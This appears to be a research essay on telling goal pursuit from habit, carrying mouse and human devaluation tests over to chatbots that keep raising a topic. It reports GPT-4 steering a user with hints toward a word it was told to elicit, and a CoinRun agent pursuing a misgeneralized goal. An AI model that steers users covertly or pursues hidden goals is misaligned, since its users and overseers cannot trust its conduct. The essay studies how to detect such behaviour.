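*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward as desirable as before but delivers it whether or not the animal acts. An animal that has kept track of the link between action and reward then acts less often. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) bases its definition of goal-directed behaviour on the two tests together. Both require more than reaching the same end by different paths, which even a marble in a bowl can do.

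### A lever for chocolate or vanilla

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), Manusky, Green and colleagues ran versions of both tests on mice whose heads were held still, which lets researchers image single brain cells. Each mouse learned to press a lever for a sweet drink, chocolate for some and vanilla for others. Once a mouse had pressed 50 times within an hour on two days in a row, which took 5.2 days on average, the researchers made the reward less predictable. A press now worked only after a varying delay, which averaged 15 seconds for one day and 30 seconds after that. One group trained on the 30-second schedule for two days and the other for seven.

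Before the devaluation test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes. On one day it got the flavour it had worked for, and on another day the other flavour. Each time, it then had ten minutes with the lever, but pressing earned no reward. The other flavour serves as a control, because a full mouse might press less for any reward. A goal-directed mouse should press less after filling up on the flavour it had worked for than after the other one.

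Of the 27 mice, those with two days of training pressed less after their own flavour, while those with seven days pressed about equally on both days. The researchers also scored each mouse by dividing its presses after its own flavour by its total presses on both days. A score of 0.5 means that devaluation made no difference, and a score near 0 means that the mouse almost stopped pressing after its own flavour.

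In the other test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. This is harsher than plain contingency degradation because pressing now reduces how much the mouse gets to drink. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and so received less. When the researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region associated with habits, the mice with longer training adjusted in both tests.

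Reward had trained both groups to make the same movement, but only one group still pressed to get the drink. The goblin habit's history of reward is therefore consistent with either kind of behaviour.

### Giving the chatbot its topic

To give a chatbot with a goblin habit the equivalent of free chocolate, a user raises goblins and discusses them fully, perhaps for ten exchanges. The user then asks for help with a software fault and doesn't mention goblins again. In a control conversation, the first ten exchanges are about football. In both conversations, the developer counts how often the chatbot brings up goblins while it deals with the fault.

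If the chatbot only has a concept-level prior for goblins, it should mention them at least as often after the goblin discussion as after the football one. The discussion doesn't remove the bias, and the earlier mentions add the priming effect that *Llama See, Llama Do* reports, although this effect may weaken as the conversation moves on. If the chatbot was pursuing one good discussion of goblins, it should mostly stop mentioning them after having it.

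The table gives invented rates for how often the first reply about the fault mentions a goblin. The last column applies the mouse score to these rates.

| | After football | After goblins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-level prior | 20% | 35% | 0.64 |
| Pursuit of one discussion | 20% | 8% | 0.29 |
| Pursuit of endless goblin talk | 20% | 35% | 0.64 |

Suppose the developer runs 50 conversations that begin with goblins, and the chatbot brings them up again in only four. That result is about 24,000 times as probable at a rate of 8% as at 35%. No count of synonyms after a word ban could provide evidence nearly as strong.

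However, the figure depends almost entirely on the 35%, and politeness could make that number wrong. People seldom return to a subject they have just exhausted, and a model trained on their conversations and then to be helpful may treat the subject as closed. If a comparison model with a known concept-level prior also drops to 10% after a long discussion, the same four mentions have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The developer therefore has to run the whole test on that model before drawing any conclusion from a fall.

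### GPT-4 and the banana

No one appears to have published a devaluation test of a chatbot's habit of raising a topic. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) came close by letting models choose conversation topics and testing how costs and rewards affected their behaviour. But a devaluation test would supply the topic in advance and check whether the model still seeks it, rather than change the incentives for choosing it.

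The closest match is a demonstration by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited a guess. When the question already suggested a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that it was a great choice. When the user suggested an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting, now at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. The apple serves the same purpose as the other flavour in the mouse experiment, since it shows that not just any fruit would satisfy the goal.

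GPT-4 said "banana" only after it had stopped trying to get the user to say it. A developer who counted mentions would have concluded that having the user say the word made the behaviour worse. The count has to include attempts to steer the conversation towards the topic, such as leading questions, and exclude replies to something the user has just said.

Ward and colleagues use the demonstration to illustrate a definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome *O* of its action *a* if some alternative *a′* would be at least as good for it once *O* was guaranteed:

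*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it)

where *EU* is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. Say that growth is worth 10 to her and watering costs 1. Watering gives her 9, and doing nothing gives 0. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, doing nothing would give 10, so she intends the growth. If watering also wets the path, guaranteeing a wet path would not make her put the can away, and the wet path is only a side effect.

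The banana exchange is limited evidence about chatbots because it consists of single examples from an old model, and the goal was in the prompt. In another example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 had no assigned goal. It told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help, but gave advice about aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. The same change could be tried on the chatbots that kept recommending outside help to users with suicidal thoughts. Nepal and colleagues' simulated users always declined, so nobody knows whether the recommendations would have stopped if the users had said they had already called a crisis line.

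Another example from Ward and colleagues shows how supplying an outcome can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Any sentence telling a chatbot that its outcome has already been achieved also changes the prompt in other ways.

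### Supplying the wrong outcome

The banana test worked because the researchers knew the goal. A developer studying why a chatbot mentions goblins has to guess the goal, and a wrong guess can make pursuit look like a bias. If the chatbot is after endless goblin talk, one discussion won't make it stop. If it is trying to sell a goblin-themed game, it should stop when the user buys the game, not when the user has talked about it. If it mentions goblins to seem charming, it may have as much reason to be charming after a long discussion as before.

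This has already happened with a simpler system. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent had not intended to get the coin. That doesn't mean it was pursuing nothing, since they describe it as having learned a different goal, to reach the end of the level.

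An action can also serve several goals at once. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. If she got the tax reduction anyway, she might still give for the other two reasons. Likewise, a chatbot that mentions goblins both to start a discussion and to amuse the user could keep mentioning them after the discussion, because they still amuse the user. To test for this, the developer would have to supply each outcome separately and then both together.

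A fall in mentions is therefore much stronger evidence than no change. Suppose the developer thinks that a chatbot pursuing the topic is equally likely to aim for one discussion of it or for endless discussion. If the rate of mentions stays at 35%, the developer can rule out the first aim, but the second fits the result as well as a concept-level prior does. The odds of pursuit then fall by half and no further, even after thousands of conversations.

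### When silence brings the topic up

In a conversational version of plain contingency degradation, the user would bring up goblins every few messages whatever the chatbot did. A chatbot pursuing the topic would then gain little by mentioning goblins itself, but it would lose nothing, so it might well keep mentioning them. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues raise a similar problem about people in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025). When pressing a key has no drawback, somebody who wants the reward should keep pressing as long as it helps at all. They therefore designed their own tests so that pressing made the reward less likely.

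A chatbot test can do the same by making the user less likely to take up the topic of goblins if the chatbot mentions them. The prompt might describe a user who enjoys folklore but loses interest in any subject that a chatbot raises first. But a considerate chatbot would avoid mentioning goblins to this user even if it had no interest in them.

A rule that involves nobody's feelings would avoid this. Suppose a support service can end each conversation with a folklore quiz. In one condition, the chatbot is told that the quiz will appear unless the chatbot has mentioned folklore. In the other, it is told that the quiz will appear only if the chatbot has mentioned folklore. A chatbot pursuing the user's engagement with folklore should avoid the topic under the first rule and mention it under the second. A biased one should mention goblins about equally often under both.

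The two conditions use almost the same words, as in the time-zone test, whereas in the devaluation test only one conversation is full of goblin talk. But a quiz may not matter to a chatbot pursuing goblin talk, and one whose goal is just to mention goblins has no reason to wait.

### Trouble with people

Neither test has transferred easily from animals to people. When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one published experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown that long training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit's group tried five times to produce such an effect, twice using Tricomi's own task, and failed each time. In another attempt, 74 students learned to prevent electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so.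 The students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

Molinero and colleagues had no more success when they changed the contingencies. In their first experiment, 50 students practised pressing two keys for coins over three days, one key for 24 two-minute blocks and the other for six. During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned none. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but not pressing earned them 90% of the time. Pressing fell from 90% of the one-second slots to 38% for the heavily practised key, and from 88% to 36% for the other. Two further experiments, with 57 and 147 students, also found no effect of the extra practice.

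The tests may still work on chatbots, because these failures came from the difficulty of giving people a detectable habit, and a developer can build a bias into a comparison model directly. The failures do show how each result can mislead. Some students kept pressing after the change, which looks like a habit, but they tended to believe that pressing still produced coins, so they were pursuing the coins with out-of-date information. A chatbot that hasn't registered that the user has already discussed goblins could make the same mistake.

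The opposite error is also possible. Molinero and colleagues cite other experiments in which people made habitual mistakes after long practice, but only when they had well under a second to prepare a response. With more time, they overrode the habit. A chatbot's restraint after a long discussion could likewise hide a bias that is as strong as before. For models that reason before answering, switching the reasoning off might be roughly equivalent to time pressure.

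De Wit and colleagues add that people who fail to adjust may have weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits. This distinction matters for language models because they can be poor at pursuing even the goals in their prompts.

### How well do models track changes in worth?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a model's use of its abilities from the abilities themselves. Their measure is

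*GD* = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result it would get by making full use of its skills. They estimated *R*\* by testing each skill separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Random pairs averaged about 15 cm. If a model measured well enough to reach 17 cm but built towers averaging 16.5 cm, its score would be 0.75.

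Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks. They measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one.

Everitt and colleagues also came close to devaluing an outcome. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash, in its standing instructions, that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Its towers got worse, especially with five blocks to choose from. This could mean that the model valued a tall tower less, or that it had picked up the careless tone of the instruction. They measured only goals given in a prompt, so their scores don't show whether a model has acquired a goal in training. They also point out that repeated measuring can be a poor sign of effort, because models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

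Another experiment changed how much a model's options were worth during a task. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, adapted a game in which players fill fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each net holds one kind of animal, and switching to another kind empties it. The number of each animal available changes, sometimes abruptly, so abandoning a half-full net is often the better choice. People tend to stick with the same net for too long.

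Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck with its first choice of animal far longer than people did. It abandoned that choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The order of the options changed at random, so it wasn't just picking the first one listed. GPT-5 also persisted longer than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent as people and filled about as many nets (an average of 39.0, compared with 38.6 for people).

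By the devaluation test, Claude's choice of animal looks like a habit, since it hardly changed when other animals became better choices. But Claude had been told to fill as many nets as possible, and it may have been pursuing that goal badly. A choice can persist after its worth changes because of habit, poor judgement of the new values or failure to notice them. Everitt and colleagues' approach suggests checking the last two separately, for example by asking the model which animal would now fill a net soonest.

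The study's main experiment, a potion-mixing game, shows that repetition alone reveals little. Players chose which potion to make and tried to find its recipe. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time. GPT-5 got the recipe right on 87% of turns, so it was mostly repeating something that worked, while Claude got it right on 7%. With acrobatic moves in place of potions, Claude's success rate rose to 45%, but it still repeated its choice 96% of the time. Each prompt listed the model's earlier choices, which may have encouraged the model to copy them.

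GPT-5's repetition could be a habit or a way of scoring points, and the experiment can't show which because the recipe never stopped working. If the researchers had changed the recipe halfway through, a model seeking points should have tried other ingredients or another potion. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original version of the game through a web browser and tended to repeat the same potions and ingredients whether or not they worked.
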